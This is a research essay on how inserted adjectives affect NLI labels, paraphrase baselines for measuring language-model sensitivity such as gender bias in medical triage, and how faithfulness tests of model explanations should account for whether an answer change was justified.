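Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tried this with a program and with people. The program stored the ratings for the 279 most common phrases and predicted the rest from up to five similar ones. The researchers measured its errors with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of ratings have the same distribution and 1 when they do not overlap. Sampling variation among the human raters accounts for about 0.05. On phrases absent from the web text, the program's lowest divergence was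 0.25.

They then asked 143 people about 96 phrases on which earlier raters had mostly agreed. Participants first tried to think of an analogy, and used it to answer if they found one, which happened 56% of the time. In those cases, their ratings were often close to the earlier ones, with an average divergence of 0.16. For "homemade", the divergence was 0.35. Most homemade things are what their names suggest, so anyone who compares homemade money with homemade cookies will conclude that homemade money is money, whereas the people who had answered freely mostly thought it was not.

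The researchers had deliberately chosen difficult nouns for "homemade", and with at most 12 ratings per phrase, no single difference was statistically significant. The overall pattern is more convincing. The harder people found it to think of an analogy for a phrase, the more their analogy-based ratings differed from the original ones. Ross and colleagues concluded that analogy explains many of these judgments but not all. This is a problem for testers because random insertion tends to create unusual phrases, and an extended list would be least reliable for those.

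### What "fake" does to a noun

The most radical response to such variation among semanticists is Partee's proposal that no adjective is privative. If guns excluded fakes by definition, "Is that gun real or fake?" would be a strange question, and the word "real" would always be redundant. She suggests that readers temporarily widen the noun's meaning. In "I don't care whether that fur is fake or real", "fur" covers both kinds. When nothing in the sentence prompts this, the noun has its usual, narrower meaning, so a law about how many guns a person may own applies only to real guns.

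Two principles that Partee developed with Kamp explain when readers stretch a noun's meaning. Under the first, readers interpret a description so that some things fit it and others do not. Under the second, they settle the meaning of the noun first and then adjust the adjective. The principles conflict in "fake gun", because no ordinary gun is fake. Partee argues that the first principle takes priority, so readers stretch "gun" until the phrase can describe something. They stretch "lion" in the same way, so that a stone lion counts as a kind of lion.

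Her other evidence is from Polish, where a speaker can put an adjective at one end of a sentence and its noun at the other. "Handsome", "skilful" and "counterfeit" allow this split, while "alleged" and "potential" do not. The traditional classification would lead us to expect "counterfeit" to behave like "alleged" rather than "handsome". If "counterfeit" is really subsective, then of these adjectives only the subsective ones allow the split. However, the Polish word for "past" also allows it, and a Polish linguist told her that the judgments are less clear-cut than her examples suggest.

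What a noun covers can also widen or narrow without an adjective. Partee compares "How many poets are there in Amherst?" with "How many poets are buried in Amherst?" The first question is only about living poets and the second only about dead ones. If what "poet" covers changes this easily, the effect of adding "dead" will depend on the verb.

Del Pinal's (2015) *Dual Content Semantics, privative adjectives, and dynamic compositionality* instead gives nouns a second layer of meaning. The first layer determines what a noun applies to. The second contains general beliefs about those things, such as what they look like, what they are for and how they come into being. As Guerrini summarizes the theory, "fake" negates the first layer and draws on the second, so a fake gun is not a gun, but somebody made it to look like one. Other adjectives draw on different beliefs. An artificial version of something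 is not the real thing but works like it, while a counterfeit is meant to both look and work like the original. This fits the finding that a mock debate and a mock execution keep different important properties.

The theory contradicts itself when "fake" occurs twice, because it entails both that somebody made a fake fake gun to look like a gun and that nobody did. Guerrini credits this objection to Joshua Martin, whose later theory removes the negation from "fake". For Martin, "fake" changes some of the noun's typical features, and readers conclude that the thing is not an N only if the changed features are incompatible with being an N. He based this partly on an experiment in which people's answers to "Is a fake N an N?" varied widely between nouns.

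Guerrini objects that people who call a fake watch a watch may have a fake Rolex in mind. He proposes repeating the experiment in Italian with the adjective before the noun, which rules out that reading. He accepts that his theory would be wrong if Italian speakers still said that *un falso orologio* might be a watch.

The other half of his definition allows for context. A fake must be *intended* to resemble the real thing, so a lump of rock on Mars that happened to look exactly like a gun would not be a fake gun. What counts as resemblance also varies, since two things can be alike in shape and unlike in size, but the negation never varies. *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs* (Ross, 2025) takes the opposite position, arguing that privative inferences are not confined to one class of adjectives and that the process that combines an adjective with a noun must itself deal with any contradiction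 between them.

Context plays a role in all of these theories, though they differ on where. Even if Guerrini is right that "fake" always negates something, an English reader still has to decide what it negates.

### How a formal semanticist can reply

Defenders of the rules can reasonably reply that some of this evidence concerns a different question. The classes specify whether a fake watch is a watch, while the two 2016 studies tested whether a *statement* about a fake watch also holds of a watch. Pavlick and Callison-Burch acknowledge this difference and accept that their results cannot settle how the sets are related.

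The distinction explains some of their most striking examples. In one, workers read that Swiss officials had launched an investigation into a man's alleged role, and inferred that there was an investigation into his role. This inference doesn't require an alleged role to be a real one. Officials can investigate a role whether or not the man had it, so "alleged" makes little difference after "investigation into". In another example, pharmacists denied selling counterfeit medicine, and workers thought this contradicted the version without "counterfeit". They could think so because "denied" creates a downward position and everyone knows that pharmacists sell medicine. The surrounding words explain much of both judgments, and a better set of rules could include them.

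This reply preserves the classes, but it doesn't help the tester much. NLI labels concern statements, so the question in the 2016 studies is the one that matters for edits. The reply also doesn't explain the results for the 798 phrases, since those raters answered the question about membership directly and their answers still varied with the noun. To explain that variation, the traditional theory needs Guerrini's hidden "Rolex" or something like it.

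The asymmetry of "fake ID" may instead come from implicature, which is what a listener infers from a speaker's choice of words beyond what the words strictly mean. Pavlick and Callison-Burch suggest this explanation but did not test it. Anyone who knows that an ID is fake ought to say so, so a listener who hears only "ID" will assume that it is genuine. The usual test for an implicature is whether a speaker can withdraw it without contradiction. "He showed them an ID, and a fake one at that" sounds fine, which gives the idea some support. The "Japanese economy" example shows the same asymmetry with an adjective that nobody considers privative, which suggests that the cause is not specific to "fake".

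The suggestion creates a problem for the traditional theory. If "ID" excludes fakes only by implicature, then a fake ID is strictly speaking an ID, as Partee would say. The correct label also then depends on whether the test counts implicatures. Inserting "fake" gives a neutral pair under strict entailment, but a contradiction under the looser standard of many NLI datasets.

The best evidence for lists comes from Pavlick and Callison-Burch's own data, where knowing the adjective was, on average, almost as good as reading the sentence. In a simplified task of deciding whether an insertion was entailed, a baseline that ignored the noun and the sentence, and gave each adjective its most common label from the training data, was right 92% of the time. Human agreement was 93%.

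However, the comparison makes the list look better than it is. About 85% of the pairs were not entailed, so always answering "no" would have scored 85%. The task also combined neutral pairs with contradictions, which testers need to tell apart. And the researchers tested only clear cases. The sizes of their datasets imply that they dropped nearly a third of the candidate pairs, about 180 of some 570, because the average rating fell in an ambiguous range. A list can give a good estimate of how many clear edits in a large batch will be entailed, but it can't establish whether a particular edit is, and for unclear edits there may be no definite answer.

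### When readers go on disagreeing

Asking readers does not always produce an answer either. In the study of 60 adjectives, the five workers agreed only moderately on the five-point scale, with a kappa of 0.44. That is below the lowest figure for SNLI's three labels, although five options give people more ways to differ. Carelessness probably does not explain all of the disagreement, since these workers had passed a qualifying test.

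The first study discarded much of its disagreement before the analysis. Its design allowed up to 12,000 pairs (four sources, 100 nouns, ten adjectives and three sentences each). The researchers dropped a pair if any worker said it made no sense, or if all three workers chose different scores. This left 5,560 pairs, 46% of the maximum. The pairs used common phrases in real sentences, so random insertions would probably fail these checks more often.

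Averages are more stable than individual answers. When a new group of workers rated a tenth of the pairs again, the consistency between the two sets of scores was 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. This suggests that how much raters disagree about a sentence depends partly on the sentence itself. Ross and colleagues suggest that raters disagree because people who read a phrase without context imagine different things. One rater pictures a fake crowd as paid actors, while another pictures painted dummies. Both may be reasoning well, and recruiting more raters would only give a more precise measure of the disagreement.

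For the 28 phrases that later received contexts, 57% of the answers given without context were "yes", 30% were "no" and 13% were "unsure". If readers were split this way on a single edit, two chosen at random would agree only 43% of the time. Three readers voting by majority would choose "yes" in about 61% of cases and "no" in 21%, and in the rest they would settle on "unsure" or reach no majority. These are new calculations, which assume that readers answer independently. A team that checked such an edit once would record a definite label, but another team would quite often record a different one.

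Ross and colleagues therefore compare a model's answers with the whole distribution of human ratings rather than with a single correct answer. Invariance and contrast tests cannot easily do the same, because both require the tester to decide first whether the correct label changed. Ratings for "homemade cat" were spread almost evenly from "definitely not" to "probably yes", so a tester who marks either answer correct scores the model against the judgment of a minority of readers.

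## The view that every edit needs a harmless edit beside it

Even if readers agreed on the correct label of every edited sentence, a flip might reveal little about the inserted word, because language models often change their answers when someone merely rewords a question. Yang and colleagues showed this with 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The patient's gender has no clinical bearing on any of the 919. When they swapped all the gendered words, an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of the questions. It changed its answer on 14.1% when they left the gender alone and paraphrased one sentence of each question. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the flips after the gender swap may reflect sensitivity to rewording rather than gender bias.

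A 70-billion-parameter version fits the argument less well. It changed its answer on 7.4% of questions after the gender swap and 6.0% after the paraphrase, a difference significant at the 5% level (p = 0.038). Gender probably had an effect of its own on the larger model, but a much smaller one than 7.4% suggests.

### Surgeons and pronouns

Yang and colleagues take their explanation from causal inference, the study of how to tell what causes what. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider a trial that compares surgery with no surgery. If several surgeons operate and some are better than others, "the effect of surgery" on a patient has no single value, because it depends on who operates. It has one only if the choice of surgeon makes no difference. They write this condition, called *treatment variation irrelevance*, as

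Y(a, k) = Y(a, k′),

where Y is the patient's outcome, a is the treatment, and k and k′ are any two versions of it.

Every edit combines the intended change with incidental ones, because the tester has to choose some wording to make it. A tester can make a patient female by changing "he" to "she", by writing "gender: female" or by choosing a different name, and a model may respond differently to each. Inserting "red" before "guitar" adds a colour, but it also makes the sentence longer and puts a new word next to "guitar".

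An experiment can still be useful when the condition fails. VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a patient who cannot choose the surgeon needs to know the average effect of surgery across surgeons. Yang and colleagues likewise settle for an average over the wordings they happened to use, and compare it with the average effect of harmless rewording.

### The matched paraphrase

The procedure has four steps:

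1. Make the targeted edit and count the share of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the tested model on all three versions, and measure how far its probabilities move from the original after each edit.
4. Subtract the paraphrase's figure from the targeted edit's figure for each item, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

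The harmless edit should match the tested edit in size because models change their answers more often after bigger rewrites. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 100 patient descriptions, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice about self-care at home in 6% of cases when the paraphrase altered 5% of the tokens, and in 14% when it altered 60%. A one-word edit would therefore look harmless beside a paraphrase of the whole text. To avoid this, the paraphrasing model gets up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target share of altered tokens.

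Their main measure of movement is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), which the analogy study used to compare sets of ratings. If P and Q are the model's probabilities before and after an edit, and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

with each sum running over the possible answers.

This invented example has four patients. The model answers yes or no, and the first three numeric columns show its probability of "yes".

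| Patient | Original | Gender swap | Paraphrase | JSD, swap | JSD, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.014 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.029 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| D | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.047 | 0.010 |

For patient A, M is 0.8 for "yes" and 0.2 for "no". The formula's two terms are 0.053 and 0.041 before they are halved, and their average is 0.047.

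Both edits flipped only patient B's answer, so the flip rate is 25% for each and doesn't distinguish them. But the swap changed the model's output more than the paraphrase did for every patient, by 0.033 on average. The standard deviation of the four differences is 0.0058, so the paired t statistic is 0.033 / (0.0058 / √4), or about 11. With four patients, a t statistic above 2.35 is significant at the 5% level.

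The test counts movement in either direction, so all four patients count, even though the swap made "yes" less likely for three of them and more likely for patient D. When a tester suspects a bias in a particular direction, Yang and colleagues recommend a regression, which estimates how far the edit shifts the answer in that direction.

### What survived the comparison

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reported that changes of gender and writing style affected models' triage decisions more than the decisions of human readers, 36 medical students. Yang and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama models with 100 patient descriptions and four edits: swapping the gender, removing it, adding uncertain language, and adding "colorful" language such as "wow" and "really". They compared each edit with the matched paraphrase on three triage questions and five measures,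 which made 120 tests. After correction for the number of tests, five were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model, so neither gender edit had a significant effect on either model.

The original comparison with people could still be right. *Any* rewording may sway models more than it sways medical students, in which case the models are still less steady, even though gender has no special role. 100 descriptions is also a small sample, and the smaller model recommended tests or referrals for 99% of the unedited cases, which left little room for its answers to flip.

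The results for style also have little bearing on minimal edits. Half of the uncertain rewrites changed more than 57% of the tokens, and the paraphraser often could not match changes that large. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases were within the tolerance.

The method did find a bias on a different task. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models 4,472 short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to turn a 50% chance into about 38%. The models were usually so confident that this rarely changed an answer. For the larger model, the gender swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than the paraphrase did, so a tester who counted only changed answers might have called the model unbiased.

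Their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of decisions about people described by age, race and gender, is less convincing. Describing a person as Black instead of white raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of a favourable "yes" by 1.00 on average, yet none of the 14 demographic contrasts differed significantly from the paraphrase. The tests ignored the direction of each change. Suppose a change of race raises the log-odds by 1 in all 70 scenarios, while paraphrases raise them by 1 in half and lower them by 1 in the other half. The changes are equal in size, but only the change of race consistently favours one group, so the null result doesn't rule out discrimination.

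### Checks on the method

A test that rarely finds an effect may be too strict. To check, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked the model whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, and every measure detected the effect. They also asked the same question after making the patient one year older. When they compared this edit with a paraphrase, four of the five measures found no significant difference on the smaller model, and the fifth was barely significant (p = 0.046). In simulations with no real effect, the tests gave a false alarm 4.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

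These checks show that the method detects enormous effects and rarely reports one that doesn't exist. The simulations are more informative about moderate effects, which the JSD usually detected and flip counts usually missed.

A simpler baseline is to run the unedited prompt several times and measure how much the answers vary by chance. The edit's effect exceeded this variation in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but 12 of those 14 effects were not significant when compared with the paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain all of the difference in results. In the later insertion tests, the model always gives its most probable answer, so rerunning the prompt would show no variation.

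### What the baseline adds to a check on meaning

Rules and human readers can determine the correct answer for an edited sentence, but not how often a model changes its answer for no good reason. That rate matters for the counterfactual test, which tries 16 insertions on each input. If each harmless insertion independently had a 3% chance of flipping the answer, about 39% of inputs would have at least one flip (1 − 0.97¹⁶). In the original test, random insertions flipped the answer for 35–39% of e-SNLI inputs. Arbitrary flips probably cluster on inputs where the model's prediction is uncertain, which would lower the share of inputs affected, but we can't tell how many of the observed flips were arbitrary without a baseline from harmless edits.

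A baseline also helps show how serious it is when an explanation leaves out the inserted word. If "black", "new" and a paraphrase would all have changed the model's output in the same way, the omission matters much less.

The baseline does not show which label is correct. Suppose that adding a colour to the hypothesis flips 40% of answers, and a matched paraphrase flips 10%. If every colour contradicts its premise, a good model should flip nearly every time, so 40% is a poor score. If the colours don't affect the correct label, the extra 30 percentage points are errors. Yang and colleagues state that their method measures sensitivity, not whether the sensitivity is appropriate. The method also can't identify which individual flips the swap's content caused, because the swap and the paraphrase may flip the answers for different patients.

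Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024) come closest to a combined approach in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*. Their premises and hypotheses differ in one phrase, as in "There are no students yet" and "There are no first-year students yet". They replaced both phrases, then determined whether the premise still entailed the hypothesis from the direction of entailment at that position and the relation between the new phrases. Changing the phrases to "people" and "women", for example, preserves the entailment. They could then compare how the model's predictions flipped after swaps that changed the correct answer and after swaps that preserved it.

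| Model | Flips when the correct label stayed the same | Flips when it changed |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| RoBERTa | 34.3% | 61.3% |
| RoBERTa, with extra training on natural logic | 27.6% | 75.4% |

BERT's figures are nearly equal, like those for gender and paraphrase on MedQA, but here the similarity is clearly a fault, because under the rules the model should have changed its answer in one column and not in the other. These are small, older models, and current ones may do much better.

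### Whether the harmless edit is harmless

A paraphrase baseline also depends on a judgment about meaning. One patient reported "a somewhat intense ache" after sneezing, and the paraphrase matched to the gender swap changed this to "a fairly intense ache". Many readers would take "fairly" to be a little stronger, and a triage decision might reasonably depend on the difference. The paraphrasing program measures how many tokens have changed, but it relies only on instructions to a language model to preserve the meaning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a clinical case is sure to preserve its meaning. If paraphrases do alter it, they change the model's answers for legitimate reasons, which raises the baseline so that real effects of the targeted edit fail to exceed it.

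*Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) instead tests whether added context is harmless by measuring its effect on accuracy. Across 26 models, adding supposedly neutral context to statistics questions did not change the number of correct answers on average. As the paper acknowledges, this does not prove that each addition was neutral. Additions that helped on half the questions and hurt on the other half would also leave the average unchanged. Changes in a model's internal representations don't settle whether an edit is harmless either. In *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026), rewrites that preserved meaning sometimes shifted these representations more than edits that changed the meaning.

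*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need for a harmless edit by rewriting twice. The method measures how much a scoring model favours positive reviews by having a language model turn a negative review positive and then turn the result negative again. Comparing the two rewrites cancels side effects such as corrected typos, provided that they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they affect the score separately from the sentiment. This cannot help with an inserted adjective, because deleting the word restores the original sentence exactly. Comparing the two rewrites is then the same as comparing the original with the edited sentence.

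### A control for inserted adjectives

A paraphrase doesn't match an insertion well, because it replaces words while the insertion adds one. A closer control would add a different adjective in the same place, one that the input already entails. In the earlier pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The targeted edit inserts "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis, and the control inserts "black".

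If both sentences are about the same suit, then in every situation where the premise is true, the hypothesis with "a suit" and the hypothesis with "a black suit" are either both true or both false. The edit therefore cannot change the label, whether it was entailment, neutral or contradiction. This includes neutral pairs, for which the position rules alone did not guarantee an unchanged label in simple captions.

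Such adjectives can come from the premise, as "black" does, or from sentences that originally contained them. Pavlick and Callison-Burch found that context often entails an adjective the writer chose to include, as with "financial" in the sentence about investor confidence. A tester could delete "financial", confirm with readers that the shortened sentence still implies it, and use the result as the original. Putting "financial" back would be the control, and inserting a random adjective in the same place would be the targeted edit. The tester would then compare the two divergences for each item, as Yang and colleagues do.

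The control and the random word should also be about equally rare and have the same number of tokens. This is hard because entailed adjectives tend to be ordinary, while those from WordNet are often obscure. If the model reacts more to "semi-formal" than to "black", the reason may be that "semi-formal" is rarer. Repeating a word from the premise could also affect the result.

Redundancy can also affect how readers interpret a sentence, since someone who specifies a black suit may seem to be distinguishing it from another suit. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) offers some reassurance. It found that people write sentences their readers could already infer, for emphasis or explanation, more often than a theory of perfectly economical speakers predicts. But that evidence concerns whole sentences, and readers may react differently to a redundant adjective.

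No published study appears to have run this control. The random-insertion test is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies it to e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA. Sample size is not much of an obstacle. Random insertions changed 1.4% of one large model's answers on ComVE. If harmless insertions changed half as many, and all insertions are treated as independent, about 3,300 of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference from changed answers alone. Siegel and colleagues ran 20,000 insertions on each dataset.

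## Does a faithfulness test need the correct answer after the edit?

A comparison with harmless edits can show that an inserted word changed a model's output, but it doesn't settle whether a faithfulness test should also check if the word ought to have changed it.

Atanasova and colleagues don't address that question. They start from a finding in cognitive science that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If inserting a word changes a model's prediction from "neutral" to "contradiction", that word explains why the model predicted "contradiction" instead of "neutral".

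The opposing view is that justified and unjustified flips are different events, so a score that pools them is hard to interpret. Two failures in the appendix to the same paper illustrate this. In one, the hypothesis describes a man singing along with a drummer, and the program adds "semi-formal" to describe the drummer. The model correctly moved from entailment to neutral, because the premise doesn't reveal how formal the drummer is. In the other, the premise has two women at a bar and the hypothesis has three. After the program inserted "together", the same model moved from contradiction to entailment and explained that two women are three women. Neither explanation mentioned the inserted word, so the test counts both cases as the same failure. But the model's new answer in the first case was correct despite the poor explanation, while its new answer in the second made no sense.

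Justified and unjustified flips also test explanations differently. The tester runs the model separately on the edited input, so the model has no record of the original and explains only its new answer. If the flip is justified, the inserted word is an ordinary reason for that answer, and any competent explanation would include it. A model that mentions the word after an unjustified flip exposes its own mistake, because the word influenced the answer without being a good reason for it. An overseer looking for hidden bias cares mostly about this second kind of report.

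Defenders of the test can reply that a perfectly faithful explanation would name the word in both cases, so omitting it counts against the explanation either way. That seems right for a single explanation. The disagreement matters more when a tester averages results across many explanations and compares models.

### Four published examples

The rules of meaning help to sort four examples that researchers have used to illustrate these tests.

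| Inserted word | Correct label | Model's answer | Flip | Does the explanation mention the word? | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" (suit) | Neutral, then contradiction | Neutral, then contradiction | Justified | No | Fails |
| "joyous" (horses) | Neutral throughout | Neutral, then contradiction | Unjustified | Yes | Passes |
| "exultantly" (enjoy) | Neutral throughout on a strict reading | Neutral, then contradiction | Unjustified on a strict reading | Yes | Passes |
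| "greyish" (building) | Entailment throughout | Neutral, then entailment | Unjustified | No | Fails |

Under the same-scene convention, adding "blue" to "suit" makes contradiction the correct label, so the model was right to change its answer. Its explanation, that a man is not a tall person, should still fail the faithfulness test. That reason applied equally before the edit, when the model answered "neutral", so it cannot explain the change.

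Joyous horses can still be scrawny, so this pair stays neutral, although strengthening the premise of a neutral pair can produce any label. The explanation mentions "joyous", so it passes the original test. It also helps the model's score on the correlational test of Siegel and colleagues, because the mention coincides with a large shift in probability. This example is good evidence for leaving the correct label out of the test, because anyone who reads the explanation can see the bad inference behind the model's wrong answer.

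In their 2025 paper, Siegel and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 72B a premise about a teacher who warns her students about their behaviour in a museum and asks them to be quiet. The hypothesis was that she is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip. Inserting "exultantly" before "enjoy" changed the model's prediction from neutral (100%) to contradiction (97.2%), and its explanation was that asking for quiet contradicts the idea of exultant enjoyment. Under a strict reading the pair is still neutral, because the teacher may want quiet now and exultation later. Under the looser standard of many NLI datasets, some annotators would probably also choose contradiction. The rules for modifiers are little help in deciding the correct label, because "trying to" resembles "wanting to", after which more specific words have no reliable effect. The explanation passes the faithfulness test whichever label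 is correct.

**Greyish building.** The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building, and the hypothesis is "An older man is outdoors". The dataset's label is entailment, but the same model gave neutral a probability of 99.8%. After "greyish" was added to describe the building, it gave entailment 93.8%, with the explanation that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Adding detail to a premise cannot undo an entailment, so the correct label did not change. A reader who thinks the man might be sweeping a lobby should label both versions neutral. The colour is irrelevant on either reading, so the flip is unjustified, even though a tester who compared only the final answer with the dataset's label would have recorded an improvement.

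The counterfactual test thus fails one justified flip and one unjustified flip, and passes one clearly unjustified flip. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so the examples don't show how common each combination is.

### What pooling does to an average

Suppose that explanations mention the inserted word in 90% of justified flips and 30% of unjustified ones. If q is the share of a model's flips that are justified, its score on the counterfactual test is

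0.9q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.6q.

A model whose flips are 60% justified scores 0.66, and one whose flips are 20% justified scores 0.42. The first looks much more faithful, although the two models explain equally well within each kind of flip. The rates are invented, but any gap between them would have a similar effect.

The newer measures share the problem because they use the same mention rate. Suppose both models also mention 10% of the words that had no influence, and a tester asks for only one level of detail. Their F-AUROC scores are then 0.78 and 0.66. F-AUROC removes the effect of how many insertions change the answer, but not the effect of which kind do.

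The share of flips that are justified also depends on where the tester adds words. Adding words to the hypothesis of an entailed pair can often justify a flip, but adding them to the premise never does if they only narrow what the premise describes. Two equally careful testers could therefore give the same model different scores.

### Another reading of the rise with accuracy

Pooling could partly explain the finding that more accurate models score as more faithful, though nobody appears to have tested this hypothesis. An accurate model would change its answer when the correct label changes and otherwise mostly keep it, so a larger share of its flips would be justified.

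Suppose 10 of every 100 insertions change the correct label. A strong model follows 9 of those changes and also flips on 2% of the other 90 insertions, which makes 9 justified flips and 1.8 unjustified ones. A weak model follows 5 of the changes and flips on 10% of the other insertions, which makes 5 justified flips and 9 unjustified ones. About 83% of the strong model's flips are justified, against 36% of the weak model's. With the mention rates above, the strong model scores 0.80 and the weak one 0.51, although both are equally good at reporting what influenced them.

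Siegel and colleagues raise a related possibility in an appendix to the 2025 paper. When a problem has one natural solution, a competent model's explanations may match its reasoning only because the model learned to write what people find plausible. They suggest testing this with tasks that have several plausible routes to an answer, and edits that affect only some of them. Their concern is why an explanation mentions a word at all, while the pooling hypothesis is about how many flips of each kind a model produces. Both effects could be present at once.

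The example tables in the appendices offer a little evidence. One table lists ten insertions that changed the answer of Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, where the model must pick the sentence that violates common sense. In four of them, the inserted word makes a sensible sentence odd, and the model then picks that sentence. This happened when rocks "mutely" sink, when it "hysterically" rains, and in two runs when Japan "silently" uses the yen. These changes are at least understandable, and all four of the model's explanations mention the word. In the other six, the word gives no good reason for the change, and only two of the explanations mention it. For example, the model changed its answer when someone put a pig into an "undamaged" pan.

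All ten flips come from one model, so differences in ability between models cannot explain the pattern. But the sample is tiny, sorting the flips takes judgment, and all four understandable flips would fall among the six mentions by chance about 7% of the time. Most of the four also leave *two* odd sentences, so they have no single correct answer and are not justified flips in the strict sense.

Eight examples from e-SNLI, produced by several models, weakly support the same conclusion. In four, the model correctly changed its label from entailment to neutral when a detail was added to the hypothesis, such as "worried" in "There are worried men outside". All four explanations used the inserted word or a closely related one. In the other four, the edit did not change the correct label, and three of the explanations mentioned the inserted word.

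One of those three shows that the sorting needs care. The premise describes two women in aprons and hairnets reaching into metal canisters, and the hypothesis says that two women are working. The dataset's label is neutral, but the model first answered "entailment". When the hypothesis became "Two sullen women are working", the model changed its answer to neutral. The correct label was neutral before and after the edit, so the flip is unjustified, but it is sensible for a model that had already concluded, perhaps reasonably, that the women were working.

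The hypothesis fits e-SNLI best, because an extra adjective often changes the correct label there. An extra adjective in a common-sense question seldom makes a different option correct, yet larger models also tended to score higher on ECQA and ComVE. Pooling may therefore explain some of the trend on e-SNLI but little of it on the other two datasets.

### The analysis that would settle it

A direct test would label each edited input with its correct answer and compute mention rates separately for justified and unjustified flips. If the hypothesis is right, the rise in mention rate with accuracy should shrink or vanish within each kind of flip. If larger models do report their influences better, the rise should remain, especially among unjustified flips. The tester could also recompute every model's score with the same mix of flips, say half of each, so that differences in the mix no longer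 affect the comparison.

Correlational measures and F-AUROC also use the insertions that did *not* change the model's answer, so these need labels too:

| | The model's answer changed | The model's answer did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct label changed** | Justified flip, if the model moved to the new label | The model missed a change that mattered |
| **The correct label did not change** | Unjustified flip | The model rightly ignored the word |

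Explanations may well mention a word more often when the model missed a change than when the word was irrelevant, because a word that bears on the question is natural to discuss. Pooling the right-hand column could therefore distort the false-alarm rate, just as pooling the left-hand column distorts the other rate.

The work would be modest compared with the original study, which used about 80,000 GPU hours. The labels don't depend on the model, so one set would serve all 75 models if they all received the same insertions. With 2,000 labelled e-SNLI insertions, a model that flips on one in ten would produce 200 flips. If half were justified, each mention rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a gap as large as 90% versus 30%, but not a small one. Readers would disagree about cases like "exultantly", which the tester could report separately.

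So a tester can detect an omission without knowing the correct answer. But to compare the rates of omission in a strong model and a weak one, the tester needs the correct answer, or at least evidence that the two models change their answers for similar reasons.

### Testing the tests

A good faithfulness metric should score a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one, whether or not the correct label matters. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, test this with pairs of explanations. They make two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons, usually by adding a different false claim to each version's prompt. For example, they add to one prompt that the singer Rihanna is a researcher, and to the other that she is a lawyer. Both versions should answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?" The explanation "Rihanna is a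 researcher, not a singer" is faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second. A metric's *diagnosticity* is how often it scores the faithful explanation higher, and random scores would give 0.5.

This design supports the idea that faithfulness is separate from correctness. "No" is the wrong answer about the real Rihanna, but the researchers can still tell which explanation matches which model because they planted the reason.

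An early version of Zaman and Srivastava's study reported a diagnosticity of 0.000 for the counterfactual test in all eight combinations of two models and four tasks. That version counted ties as failures, and tests with yes-or-no results often tie, so the figure doesn't show that the test is far worse than a coin toss. The published version gives half a point for a tie. Under this rule, the score for *simulatability*, which measures whether an explanation helps a second model predict the first one's answer, rose from 0.013 to 0.501 for one model on fact-checking. Nearly all of its comparisons must have been ties.

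The published version has no figure for the counterfactual test because the researchers concluded that their method cannot evaluate it. The method compares a metric's scores for two finished explanations, but the counterfactual test changes the input and has the model write a new explanation, so the prepared pair no longer applies. The zeros are therefore not evidence that the test fails. The method cannot evaluate the correlational versions either, because it requires a score for each explanation and a correlation describes a whole dataset.

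Of the metrics the researchers could evaluate, the best overall replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and measures how far its confidence in the answer falls. On fact-checking, this metric scored 0.828 for one model and 0.893 for the other. When the researchers recorded only whether the answer changed, the first model's score fell to 0.500. This is compatible with the finding of Siegel and colleagues that probabilities hardly affect the overall score, because the two studies measure different things. A yes-or-no result carries little information about one explanation, but an average over thousands of them can still be informative.

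The results depend on whether the altered models learned the planted facts. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether each model assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. The models nearly always did on fact-checking, but less than half the time on a task about capital cities, perhaps because the false facts conflicted with very familiar ones. The researchers advise against relying on the main results for that task.

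### Predicting what an edit will do

A different approach avoids both the correct label and the search for a particular word. If an explanation is good, it should help someone predict how the model will respond to related inputs. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, apply this standard with a system called CHIVE, which they released in August 2026. It works in four steps:

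1. It samples 30 responses from a model to each prompt.
2. A second model reads them and flags unexpected behaviour.
3. An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples the model again and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. An independent AI judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

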